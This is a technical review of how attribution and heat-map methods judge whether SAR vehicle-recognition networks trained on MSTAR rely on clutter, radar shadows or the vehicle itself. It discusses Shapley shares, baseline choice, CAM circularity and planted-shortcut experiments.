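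The clutter's share fell in all eight networks, but by very different amounts. A-ConvNet's dropped from 35.9% to 6.6%, so this network appears to have used mostly the clutter's brightness. The interactions between target and clutter support this. A network needs both regions to compute their brightness ratio, and A-ConvNet's interaction fell from 4.5 to 0.7 once that ratio stopped predicting the class. The interaction fell in the other seven networks too.

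In ConvNeXt-Tiny the clutter's share fell only from 49.7% to 45.3%, and in the two ResNets it barely changed. Li and colleagues conclude that large networks memorise the texture of the clutter. They inferred this by elimination, because they didn't alter the texture itself. Vehicle echoes that fall outside the mask would also have remained after the change in brightness.

Shaya's experiments provide separate evidence that the clutter contains more than a brightness cue. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, so the grass could not be compared with the vehicle, and stretched the contrast using only the visible pixels, which removes most differences in overall brightness. A ConvNeXt-Small trained on these chips still classified 73.3% of the test chips correctly. A small network trained from scratch reached 61.8%, so a network can use the remaining cues without being large or pretrained.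 Some of this accuracy may come from shadow rather than grass, because the tip of a tall vehicle's shadow can extend into the visible border. These networks also had only the border to use, whereas A-ConvNet, which was also given the vehicle, made little use of the clutter after the change in brightness.

It is also unclear whether size is the cause. The four largest networks (MVGGNet, the ResNets and ConvNeXt-Tiny) are also the four that were pretrained on photographs. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pretraining gave filters better texture and shape properties, so pretraining could explain why these networks use texture. But in the one comparison in their paper, pretraining lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter. Separating the effects of size and pretraining would require training both large and small networks with and without pretraining.

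Test accuracy also fell in all eight networks, by 3 points in ConvNeXt-Tiny and 15 in EfficientNet-B0. Li and colleagues explain that changing the training clutter made it less like the test clutter. These losses therefore don't measure how much of the original accuracy came from the shortcut.

### How firm are the percentages?

A region's share of the class score can differ from its share of the decision. If the grass raised the scores of all ten vehicles equally, Shapley values would assign it part of the T72's score even though it made the network no more likely to answer "T72". Dividing up the gap between the T72's score and the runner-up's would avoid this.

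The fill value also affects the classes unequally. If 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise, the average fill value is about 0.08. The mean clutter brightness in the training chips is 0.084 for the ZSU234 and 0.215 for the BTR70. Replacing the clutter with noise would then leave the ZSU234's background about as bright as before but darken the BTR70's by more than 60%. This difference could partly explain why Li and colleagues found that the smaller networks rely on clutter more for vehicles with a low SCR.

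Negative contributions complicate the percentages further. In A-ConvNet, the target region's contribution is negative for the four vehicles with the lowest SCR, so on average the score for those classes rises when noise replaces the vehicle. The network's overall target share of 44.5% mixes these four classes with six in which the vehicle helps. Li and colleagues calculate each share as

*φᵢ* / Σ |*φⱼ*|,

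with absolute values below the line, because the total score varies between networks, classes and fill values. When a region counts against the class, the shares no longer add up to 100%. The BTR70 in the masking study shows the effect. Its clutter earns 75 of the 100 points, but the absolute values add up to 111, so the formula gives it 67%.

The shares can change considerably with the set-up, as another study from the same group shows. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used only two regions, target and clutter, with a black fill and masks from a detector that looks for unusually bright pixels. The clutter's share was 55.7% for MVGGNet and 27.7% for A-ConvNet, compared with 34.2% and 35.9% in the three-region study. The shadow may be one reason. It is too dark for the detector, so it probably counted as clutter,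 and MVGGNet had the largest shadow share of all eight networks. But the training data also differed, so the masks and the fill may not explain the whole change.

The two-region study also shows that a tighter crop does not guarantee a smaller clutter share. ECCNet used only the central 64 by 64 pixels, yet its clutter share was 46.7%, compared with 34.5% for TDDA, which used 128 by 128.

Baseline Shapley scores also depend only on the few images used to compute them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that one can change which features are sufficient for a classifier's answer without changing its Baseline Shapley scores. With three regions, the scores depend on eight versions of each chip, in which the grass is either the original or noise. Two networks that respond identically to all eight get the same clutter share, even if only one still recognises the T72 on sand.

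## Do the networks use the radar shadow, and can the methods detect it?

Hiding a region means replacing it with a fill, usually black, and measuring how much the network's output changes. A radar shadow is already nearly black, so a black fill barely changes it. A low value for the shadow can therefore mean either that the network ignores the shadow or that the method can't detect its use.

### How a black fill hides a dark region

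Suppose a network's score for the T72 is

*S* = 5 − 10*s*,

where *s* is the average brightness, from 0 to 1, of the ground on which a T72's shadow would fall. The darker that ground, the higher the score. In one chip the shadow has a brightness of 0.02, so the score is 4.8. Grass in the same place, with a brightness of 0.3, would give a score of only 2.

Integrated gradients multiplies the shadow's distance from the reference image by the average slope, which is −10 here. The result depends on the reference:

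- black: (0.02 − 0) · (−10) = −0.2
- clutter brightness: (0.02 − 0.3) · (−10) = +2.8

With a black reference, the shadow seems to count slightly against the T72. The arithmetic is correct, since an all-black image scores 5, the chip scores 4.8, and the attributions must add up to the difference, −0.2. The credit for darkness is already included in the black image's score, which is not distributed among the pixels.

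Occlusion and Baseline Shapley give the same two numbers in this example. In a real network the slope varies along the path, but with a black reference it is still multiplied by the same small factor. A black reference would give as large an attribution as the clutter reference only if the average slope along its path were 14 times as steep.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show the same problem with photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With a black reference, their map for a correctly recognised killer whale leaves the black parts of the whale blank. A reference of any other constant colour hides the parts of that colour. In their medical example, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, yet with a reference of 0 it receives no attribution for a prediction that the patient is at high risk.

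### Which methods can register a shadow?

Bauer and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend deconvolution, the plain gradient and input times gradient for judging the shadow. Input times gradient doesn't clearly belong on that list, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which is close to zero in a shadow. In the example it gives 0.02 · (−10) = −0.2. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same result, as it does for every linear score.

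Preprocessing can rescue it. Many programs subtract the mean brightness from every pixel before the chip enters the network. If the mean is 0.3, the shadow's value becomes −0.28, the slope is still −10, and the product is +2.8. Zero now stands for an average grey, and black is a negative number. (Many programs also divide by the standard deviation. That leaves the product unchanged, because the slope changes by the inverse factor.)

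Subtracting the mean also changes the result of integrated gradients. Bauer and colleagues used the software library Captum with its default settings, which set the reference to zero. After the mean is subtracted, zero is grey. Bauer and colleagues normalised their chips and describe their references as black, which suggests that black stayed at zero. In that case, neither input times gradient nor integrated gradients can detect the shadow. If they did subtract the mean, both methods could detect it, and the warning wouldn't apply to their own maps.

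The plain gradient is 10 in the example, whatever the shadow's brightness, so it registers the shadow. But it gives only the size of the slope and doesn't show whether a darker patch would raise or lower the T72 score. Its faithfulness was also low for all six networks. The faithfulness test may partly explain this, since it hides pixels and compares the drop in the network's score with the map. If the test hides pixels by making them black, hiding a shadow barely changes the score, and a map that correctly marks the shadow gets a lower faithfulness rating.

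Deconvolution doesn't need pixel values or a reference, but it sets negative values to zero between layers, and in a deep network some of the evidence for a dark patch may be negative. GradientSHAP, as Bauer and colleagues describe it, compares the chip with noisy copies of itself. The noise makes a pixel brighter about as often as darker, so the shadow's attributions in the example would average out to roughly zero. In a linear network, the vehicle's attributions would too.

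### What the outline gives away

Researchers had shown that shadows contain class information before deep networks became dominant in the field. In *Applying target shadow models for SAR ATR*, Papson and Narayanan (2007) built a classifier that used only the shadow. They separated the shadow from the background and described its boundary with a chain code, a list of the small steps that lead around the outline. For each vehicle they fitted hidden Markov models, which give the probability of such a sequence, and they used an ensemble of these models to classify new shadows. The code does not include the brightness inside the shadow or the texture of the grass. Their earlier paper, *Modeling of target shadows for SAR image classification* (2006), stresses that the approach depends on a good division of the image into shadow, bright returns and background.

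A shadow is a projection of the vehicle's profile, so some viewing angles are more informative than others. From the side, the outline can show the length of the hull and the position of the turret, but many armoured vehicles would cast a similar block from the front. *Classification via the shadow region in SAR imagery* (2012) addresses this by combining two views taken at right angles. On five MSTAR vehicles, the shadow-only classifier averaged over 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Its output was independent of that of a classifier based on the vehicle's bright points, so the two can complement each other. With more views, the algorithm in Dickey and Doerry's *Recovering shape from shadows in Synthetic Aperture Radar imagery* can reconstruct the object's shape from the sequence of shadows.

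Neural networks don't necessarily benefit from a shadow in its raw form. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) compares networks given different cut-outs from MSTAR chips. ES-CNN, a network designed for SAR, reached 96% accuracy with the target region alone. Adding the shadow's raw pixels lowered this to 79%. The paper argues that the network can't extract the shadow's features because the target is so much brighter. This would explain why adding the shadow didn't help, but not why accuracy fell by 17 points.

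The researchers then replaced the shadow's pixels with a binary mask, which makes the outline easy to see. They also stretched the training shadows to match the test angle and added a module to the network. With these changes, ES-CNN reached 99%. The shadow may account for only part of this result, because the added module alone took A-ConvNet above 98% on the target region. The masks came from thresholds applied to the radar image itself, so they couldn't reveal the label as a 3D model of the labelled vehicle could. The researchers also warn against relying on shadows when the depression angle changes a lot. At 30°, a vehicle's shadow is only about half as long as at 17°.

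Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing achieved 77.0% accuracy on all ten MSTAR vehicles from shadows alone, whereas Belloni and colleagues measured 16%. Two differences may help explain the gap: Belloni and colleagues' network had not been trained on masked chips, and a patch with a brightness of 0.02 on a black background has hardly any visible outline. The 77.0% could also be somewhat too high. If Heiligers and Huizing's masks came from 3D models, as SARbake's do, the shape of the cut-out would identify the vehicle even where the radar image doesn't show the edge of the shadow.

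### Networks trained on complete chips

A network may not use the shadow when the vehicle and the grass are also visible, even though a shadow alone can identify a vehicle. Belloni and colleagues call the shadow the least used of the three regions. Yet blackening it cut their network's accuracy from 98% to 65%, a large drop for a change from nearly black to black. Accuracy fell further when they hid the other regions, and they suggest this is because a chip with a blackened shadow still looks much like the original. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the 33-point loss more puzzling.

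Blackening a shadow leaves its outline unchanged or makes it sharper, so the network can't have lost the silhouette. The masks may be responsible. If a shadow mask overlaps the long side of a 7 m by 3 m vehicle by two pixels, it blackens 70 of the vehicle's 525 pixels. Blackening the shadow can also remove multipath echoes from the vehicle. The test attributes the effect of either loss to the shadow.

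Another explanation is that the network may react to the smoothness of a blackened shadow. Receiver noise and leakage from nearby bright points make a real shadow slightly grainy, so a patch of exact zeros is smoother than anything in the training set. The earlier ZSU234 result also suggests this, since the network recognised that target better with both shadow and grass blackened than with only the shadow blackened.

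Accuracy falls by 86 points for the BRDM2 and 85 for the D7, but by no more than three for the 2S1, BTR70 and T72. This difference could arise because the 3D models fit some vehicles badly, or because the network tends to treat a smooth black patch as a sign of a particular vehicle. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Li and colleagues used a noise fill instead of black, and the shadow's share of the class score was between 20% and 33%, the smallest of the three regions in all eight networks. But the shadow is also small. If it covers 7% of the chip and the clutter covers 90%, A-ConvNet's shares of 19.6% for shadow and 35.9% for clutter mean that an average shadow pixel contributes about seven times as much as an average clutter pixel.

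The share credited to the shadow depends on how bright the noise is. If the 0.1 in N(0, 0.1) is the standard deviation, the average is about 0.08, and the shadow in the example would get +0.6. If it is the variance, the average is 0.25 and the shadow gets +2.3. Both values are below the +2.8 for replacement with grass. But a noisy patch on the ground is unfamiliar to the network, and any confusion it causes would add to the shadow's share.

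Some of the evidence also belongs to the shadow and the clutter jointly, because a dark patch has an outline only against something brighter. If an outline is worth 2 points and disappears when either region is hidden, Shapley values give each region 1 point. Clutter would therefore get some of the credit even in a network that uses shadow outlines correctly and doesn't use the grass as a shortcut. In Li and colleagues' results, the interaction between shadow and clutter is positive in all eight networks. In MVGGNet it is the largest of the three interactions, at 5.15, compared with 5.11 for target and shadow and 4.16 for target and clutter.

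Shaya's results with networks trained on chips without the vehicle suggest a smaller role for the shadow. Enlarging the black square that covered the vehicle from 64 to 96 pixels lowered ConvNeXt-Small's accuracy only from 74.9% to 73.3%. For a vehicle 2.5 m high and 3 m wide, seen from the side at 15°, the larger square cuts the visible part of the shadow from about 4.4 m to 1.2 m. The outer shadow therefore added very little to the information already available from the grass. The accuracy of the small network that Shaya trained from scratch fell further, from 68.4% to 61.8%, but the larger square hid more grass as well as more shadow. Neither network had a vehicle to combine with its shadow, and both squares hid the part of the shadow nearest the vehicle, so these figures don't rule out a larger role in complete chips.

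### Choosing what to put in the shadow's place

The table shows the results of applying several fills to the earlier score, 5 − 10*s*, with a shadow brightness of 0.02. The last column describes what each fill would measure in a real network, which can also respond to texture and outlines.

| Fill | Average brightness | Shadow's attribution | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.2 | The faint brightness left in the shadow, and any reaction to a perfectly smooth patch |
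| Fresh noise that matches the shadow | 0.02 | 0 | Stray echoes and texture inside the mask |
| Li and colleagues' noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.08 | +0.6 | Part of the darkness, and any reaction to the noise |
| Flat grey at clutter brightness | 0.3 | +2.8 | The darkness, but the outline remains as the edge of a smooth patch |
| Synthesised clutter | 0.3 | +2.8 | The darkness and the outline together |
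| White | 1 | +9.8 | The contrast with ground brighter than any grass |

Filling the shadow with fresh noise at its original brightness would help to explain Belloni and colleagues' result, because it would change the shadow's interior but keep its silhouette. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the perfectly smooth black patch would have caused most of the original loss. If accuracy fell to about 65% again, the network must have used something inside the mask, such as echoes from the vehicle.

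The general-purpose alternatives that Sturmfels and colleagues compare suit the shadow less well. One is an image with every pixel moved as far as possible from its original value. This turns the shadow white and gives the +9.8 in the table. They object that such an image still contains a lot of information about the original. Another alternative, a blurred copy of the chip, leaves the middle of a large shadow dark and mainly changes its border. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) mentions averaging the attributions from a black and a white reference. In the example this gives (−0.2 + 9.8)/2 = +4.8, the same as a medium grey reference of 0.5, which is still much brighter than the grass.

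Filling the shadow with synthesised clutter comes closest to testing what the network would lose if the vehicle cast no shadow. Belloni and colleagues propose a version of this as further work, with fill values that follow the distribution of the clutter. Drawing each pixel independently would produce too fine a grain, because neighbouring pixels of real grass are correlated, and the filled patch would still have a visible edge in the shape of the shadow. Copying real grass avoids this, but the source of the grass matters. Grass from the same chip gives the network more of the texture that may already identify the vehicle, which could make up for the missing shadow. Grass from another vehicle's chips introduces evidence for the wrong class, and the resulting errors would be mistaken for an effect of removing the shadow.

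## Does a heat map that falls on the vehicle show that the network is sound?

A heat map that falls on the vehicle may mean that the network uses the vehicle, or only that the method tends to highlight vehicles, whatever the network uses. Researchers who design CAM methods for SAR usually assume that the network uses the vehicle, so they count such a map as a success for the method. Those who train networks to ignore clutter assume instead that the map is accurate and credit the network.

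### Multiplying the map by the chip

On MSTAR, ordinary CAM methods often produce a blob that is larger than the vehicle or covers only part of it. The developers of Self-Matching CAM (2021) wanted a sharper outline. Their method matches each feature map to the chip in size and multiplies the two pixel by pixel. It then adds up the products, using weights from an existing CAM method. If *x*(*p*) is the chip's brightness at pixel *p*, *Aₖ*(*p*) the resized feature map and *wₖ* its weight, the heat map is

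Σₖ *wₖ* · *Aₖ*(*p*) · *x*(*p*) = *x*(*p*) · Σₖ *wₖAₖ*(*p*).

The brightness is the same for every feature map, so it can be moved outside the sum. The result is an ordinary class activation map multiplied by the radar image, which is why its outlines look precise. Much of that detail comes from the image and would appear with almost any network.

The table shows what the multiplication does when the vehicle has a brightness of 1 and the grass 0.2, a typical ratio for MSTAR.

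| Ordinary map | Vehicle | Grass | Vehicle, multiplied | Grass, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vehicle counts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every pixel counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The grass counts more | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In all three cases the vehicle ends up brighter than the grass, even when the ordinary map shows more evidence per pixel in the grass. A nearly black shadow disappears from the map. Input times gradient has the same weakness.

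*SC-SM CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2021) built on this method. It uses spectral clustering, which groups similar items, to work with a few groups of feature maps instead of hundreds of separate maps.

CS-CAM, which Li, Chen and colleagues developed at Xidian University, uses the multiplied chips differently. It runs the network on each one and records how the score for the class changes:

Δ*ⱼ* = *f*(*Aⱼ* · *x*) − *f*(*x*).

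Feature map *j* then gets the weight exp(Δ*ⱼ*) / Σ exp(Δ*ₖ*). If two feature maps change the score by −1 and −3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. CS-CAM sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and its feature map's weight, and adds up the resulting maps. The chip's brightness affects the weights but doesn't multiply the final map, so CS-CAM can highlight grass if the network recognises the class from grass. It can't show evidence against a class, because no weight is negative.

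*Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCC-CAM, which disturbs the whole chip more and more until the predicted class changes, and measures how much the network's internal activations have changed. The method doesn't multiply by the chip, and it avoids the blacked-out patches of an occlusion test. But an activation can change a lot without much effect on the prediction, so the size of the change is only indirect evidence of importance.

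### Scores that don't depend on where the vehicle is

The papers presenting all four methods also measured changes in the network's confidence. This test can be fair to a map that highlights grass, because it measures only whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network.

The Self-Matching CAM paper tested its maps by hiding either the highlighted part of each chip or everything else. A map did well if the network's confidence fell a lot in the first test and little in the second. However, the paper interpreted a large fall as a sign that the map covered the whole target, which again assumes that the network uses the vehicle. It also reported that a network trained on complete chips couldn't classify the masked chips, whichever CAM method had supplied the masks. A new network trained on chips masked with Self-Matching CAM could classify both masked and complete chips. The masked chips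 therefore contained enough information, but the original network couldn't use it. It may have relied on something outside the highlighted area, or the dark surroundings may have confused it. Neither explanation supports the idea that the map had found what the network used.

Feng and colleagues used an insertion check, which starts from an empty image, adds the pixels that the map ranks highest and records the network's confidence. With 5% of the pixels, an area slightly larger than a vehicle, confidence was 0.593 for SC-SM CAM and 0.033 for Self-Matching CAM. For SC-SM CAM, it reached 0.815 at 20% of the pixels, fell to 0.267 at 60% and rose to 0.886 at 80%. If the network relied only on the vehicle, adding the grass around it shouldn't reduce confidence by two thirds. The added grass may have counted as evidence for another class, or a half-filled background may have been as unlike the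 training images as a black square is.

Cui and colleagues tested SCC-CAM on MSTAR and on OpenSARShip, a dataset of radar images of ships. They report that it scored better than traditional methods on measures of confidence drop, confidence increase and information content.

Li, Chen and colleagues used four scores for CS-CAM. One is the average fall in confidence after multiplying the chip by its heat map, where CS-CAM did best. Another is the proportion of chips for which confidence rises instead. This was exactly 13.6% for seven of the eight methods and 4.5% for the other. These figures equal 3 and 1 out of 22, so the sample may have been very small. A third score, infidelity, disturbs the chip by random amounts *P* and averages

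( Σ *Pᵢ* · *mapᵢ* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *P*)] )²,

the squared difference between the change that the map predicts and the actual change in the output. The fourth is the largest change in the map when the chip changes slightly.

Eigen-CAM had the best infidelity, 0.452 compared with 0.537 for CS-CAM, and its fall in confidence was 60.3%, only three points worse than CS-CAM's. But Eigen-CAM does not use the class score. It extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps and produces the same map for every class. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a method explains why the network chose a particular class.

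Li, Chen and colleagues also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the CS-CAM maps deteriorated. The maps therefore depend on what the network has learned, but they could still be wrong about which pixels matter.

### The circle, premise by premise

Judging a method by how well its maps fit the vehicle involves four steps:

1. The network classifies nearly every chip correctly, so it uses the vehicle.
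2. A correct heat map of this network must therefore lie on the vehicle.
3. The new method's maps lie on the vehicle more closely than those of older methods.
4. The new method is therefore more faithful.

Someone who then uses the method to check a network adds three more:

5. The method is faithful.
6. Its maps of this network lie on the vehicle.
7. The network therefore uses the vehicle.

The conclusion in step 7 is already assumed in step 1, so the maps add no evidence for it. Step 1 is also doubtful on MSTAR, where ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 98.2% of the test chips correctly although clutter accounted for half of its class score. Step 4 wouldn't follow even if the network did use the vehicle, because a program that outlines the brightest object in the chip without running the network would also satisfy step 3.

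In the CS-CAM paper, Li, Chen and colleagues blamed the method when Grad-CAM highlighted the background in early layers. But when they compared networks with accuracies of 18%, 85% and 98%, they found that the highlighted area shrinks towards the vehicle as accuracy rises, and concluded that the more accurate networks had learned the target's features better. Without an independent test, we can't tell whether the method or the network is responsible for a highlighted patch of grass.

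Li, Chen and colleagues also used CS-CAM to map the evidence that a chip showing a BTR60 belonged to other classes. For the similar BTR70 and BRDM2, the map highlighted the vehicle. For the D7 it was blank, and for the ZSU234 it highlighted the background. They see this as evidence that the network distinguishes the classes well. But CS-CAM keeps only positive evidence, so if the map is right, something in the grass raised the ZSU234's score. That would be a sign of the shortcut, even though they say the network relies mainly on the vehicle.

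Bauer and colleagues, at Sandia, avoid the circular reasoning by using localisation to describe the network rather than to grade the attribution method. Whether a network should use the vehicle is a separate question from whether it does, and a good method has to expose a bad network. A map's position is evidence about the network only if the map passes a faithfulness test, which ignores where the vehicle is. If a faithful map falls on the grass, the method has worked, but there is reason to doubt the network.

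Circular reasoning is less of a problem for Shapley values calculated for whole regions. These values come directly from the network's outputs with regions visible and hidden, so their justification doesn't depend on the result falling on the vehicle. Researchers who train networks to ignore clutter often use them for this purpose, but the training can interfere with the measurement in other ways.

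### HDANet: heat maps as training labels

Li and colleagues designed HDANet to separate the vehicle from the clutter inside the network. One part of HDANet produces a mask with values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the feature maps by it, which suppresses features outside the mask. Training favours small masks and includes a segmentation task, which is to mark the target area. Training also rewards similar features for versions of the same chip altered by rotation, noise or randomly replaced pixels.

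The labels for the segmentation task are heat maps made by applying a variant of Grad-CAM to an already trained VGG-16. This variant combines the classes and uses repeated averaging to remove bright clutter. Li and colleagues say that the labels retain the useful target and shadow areas. However, MVGGNet, a smaller relative of VGG-16, had the highest clutter share in the same paper. If the VGG-16 behaved similarly, its heat maps could lie on the vehicle while most of its score came from the grass. Even if the labels outline the vehicle well, they may not explain the VGG-16's score well.

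The regions for the Shapley values came from the bright-pixel detector instead, and HDANet's clutter share was 15.4%, the lowest of six networks. Li and colleagues also tested the networks on real radar images from other places. The training images showed three vehicles, the BRDM2, T72 and ZSU234, on one stretch of grass, and the test images showed the same types of vehicle on grass elsewhere. The last column gives the accuracy of two networks trained and tested on chips from which the detector had removed the clutter.

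| Network | Clutter share | Accuracy on other grass | Accuracy with clutter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDANet | 15.4% | 94.8% | – |
| SNINet | 26.0% | 67.0% | – |
| A-ConvNet | 27.7% | 69.1% | 85.3% |
| TDDA | 34.5% | 73.1% | – |
| ECCNet | 46.7% | 76.9% | 83.4% |
| MVGGNet | 55.7% | 73.5% | – |

HDANet has the lowest clutter share and by far the highest accuracy, as its designers intended. Among the other five networks, though, those with a higher clutter share are mostly more accurate on unfamiliar grass. Removing the clutter also raised A-ConvNet's accuracy by 16 points and ECCNet's by only 6.5, although ECCNet had the larger clutter share. Clutter share alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will perform in a new field. These results don't show that using clutter helps, because the networks differ in many other ways.

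Suppressing the clutter also explains only part of HDANet's lead. A version without the mask, the altered chips or the comparison of features already reached 86.6%, about ten points more than ECCNet. The altered chips raised this to 87.1%, the mask to 92.3% and the comparison to 94.8%. The spread between training runs shrank from 7.3 points to less than one.

### Replacing the clutter during training

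In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) start with networks already trained on MSTAR. They copy every training chip, keeping the target and shadow but replacing the clutter with random noise or sometimes removing it. They then train the network to classify both versions correctly and to produce similar features for both in its last convolutional layer. The penalty for dissimilar features gives the most weight to those that differ most.

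They trained six networks this way and calculated Shapley shares with the SARbake masks. On average, the target's share rose by 23.2 percentage points, to 64%, and the clutter's fell by 25.4 points, to 7%. Accuracy on the ordinary test chips fell by at most 1.3 points.

The lower clutter share is partly a direct result of the training. Write *t*, *s* and *c* for target, shadow and clutter, and *v* for the output when only the listed regions are visible. The clutter's Shapley value is

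⅓ [*v*(*tsc*) − *v*(*ts*)] + ⅙ [*v*(*tc*) − *v*(*t*)] + ⅙ [*v*(*sc*) − *v*(*s*)] + ⅓ [*v*(*c*) − *v*(nothing)].

Training pushes the first bracket towards zero, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer with and without the clutter. A low value there shows only that the training worked for the kind of change it included. The other brackets are more informative, since no training chip lacked the vehicle or the shadow. They include the network's score for clutter alone, which the training didn't directly penalise. A table listing the four terms separately would therefore be better evidence than the total.

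Peng and colleagues ran a more independent test, pasting the vehicles and their shadows onto real ground from large MSTAR scenes. The six original networks lost between 48 and 73 points of accuracy, but after the new training none lost more than five. Real ground differs from the noise and blank backgrounds used in training, so the networks had learned to ignore more than those particular backgrounds.

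But the pasted chips have a seam around the vehicle and its shadow. Only the retrained networks were trained on images with such seams, so some of the original networks' losses may be due to the seams. The seam's outline can also help the retrained networks. Peng and colleagues used SARbake's masks, which follow the labelled vehicle's silhouette, for the Shapley values. If they also used these masks for the training copies and the pasted chips, the seam would partly reveal the class in both training and testing.

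Brightening the clutter instead of replacing it gave less reassuring results. When the original grass was made 3 dB brighter, or about 1.4 times as bright, the retrained ResNet18 lost 17.5 points of accuracy, even though its clutter share of 4.7% was the lowest of the six. MVGGNet, with a share of 6.7%, lost only 2.1 points. A network with a clutter share below 10% can therefore still lose accuracy when the clutter changes.

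### IRASNet: a low clutter share and a large loss

IRASNet, by Jang and colleagues, is trained on simulated SAMPLE chips to recognise measured ones. During training it receives masks of the target and shadow and learns to find both regions in its own feature maps, so that it can suppress everything else. It also uses the training method of an earlier network, DANN, which penalises features that reveal whether a chip is an original simulation or an altered copy.

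Jang and colleagues compared four training methods. For each method, they summed the absolute SHAP values of the pixels in each region. They then tested the networks on measured chips with new backgrounds from rural and urban scenes, and on chips whose own clutter was 3 dB brighter.

| Method | Clutter share | Accuracy on measured chips | Points lost with new background | Points lost with brighter clutter |
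|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 36% | 91.5% | 5.0 | 26.9 |
| Contrastive feature alignment | 28% | 86.2% | 1.5 | 41.0 |
| HDANet | 20% | 88.9% | 1.2 | 26.4 |
| IRASNet | 6% | 96.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |

IRASNet had the highest accuracy under all three conditions, which is good evidence for the training method. The clutter shares are less convincing as an explanation for that accuracy. IRASNet's clutter share was a sixth of DANN's, but the two lost nearly the same amount of accuracy when the clutter became brighter. With new backgrounds, IRASNet lost more accuracy than HDANet, although its clutter share was much smaller.

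The way Jang and colleagues processed the SHAP values may have made the clutter look less important. They excluded values more than 40 dB below the top of their scale. If 20 dB means a factor of ten, as in their formula for the SCR, this removes everything below 1% of the maximum. Suppose each of a vehicle's 525 pixels has a value of 1 and each of the other 15,859 pixels has a value of 0.009. The pixels off the vehicle make up 21% of the total before the cut and none of it afterward. The cut could therefore remove a faint texture that covers a whole field.

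The masks are another weakness. Jang and colleagues used the same segmentation method to make the training masks and to separate the vehicles from their backgrounds for both clutter tests. If the method labels an echo from the vehicle as clutter, IRASNet is trained to suppress that echo. The chips with new backgrounds also lack it, so testing on them can't show whether losing it would matter. If the SHAP regions came from the same method, the echo would count as clutter there too. Li and colleagues' test on other grassland avoids this problem. The radar recorded the vehicles where they stood, with their own shadows and echoes, so the test needed no masks to create the new surroundings.

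## Can a heat map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Nobody knows exactly how much a given MSTAR network relies on the grass, so its heat map can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers who work with X-rays and photographs avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, confirm that the network has learned to use it, and then check whether an attribution method reveals it. High accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the test images often contain the same one, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

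Finding a shortcut in a heat map also depends on whether the reader knows what to look for. Radar researchers have suspected since 2004 that the grass in MSTAR images could act as a shortcut, but they have no such suspicion to guide them with a new dataset.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Suppose an engineer receives a finished network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations would help her find out.

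They trained networks to estimate an age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in knees and tell ten dog breeds apart. In each task they gave one class an artefact, either a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network used the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class that had been given the artefact. They called the network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every artefact.

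Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black reference image, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive gradients back to the pixels. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

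They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the spurious network's map of an image with the artefact, against an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious and the normal network's maps of an image without the artefact. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only ordinary images would notice nothing.
- **False alarm:** the two networks' maps of an image with the artefact. A high value is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the network uses the artefact.

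The table shows the results for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
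| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none marked the blur. The blur results were hardly better for knees and dogs, where the best value was 0.35.

The methods also highlighted the tag when the network didn't use it, so a user could learn very little from seeing it highlighted. On the hand X-rays, the normal networks' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag, not far below the spurious networks' scores. On the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the networks that ignored it (0.76) than for those that relied on it (0.71).

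Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that users can't detect an unknown tag from the maps when they see only images without it. Their results clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which is weak by the study's own rule. But the engineer has only one network and no normal one to compare it with, so she can't tell that its maps are unusual. The maps of two normal networks might also differ by as much.

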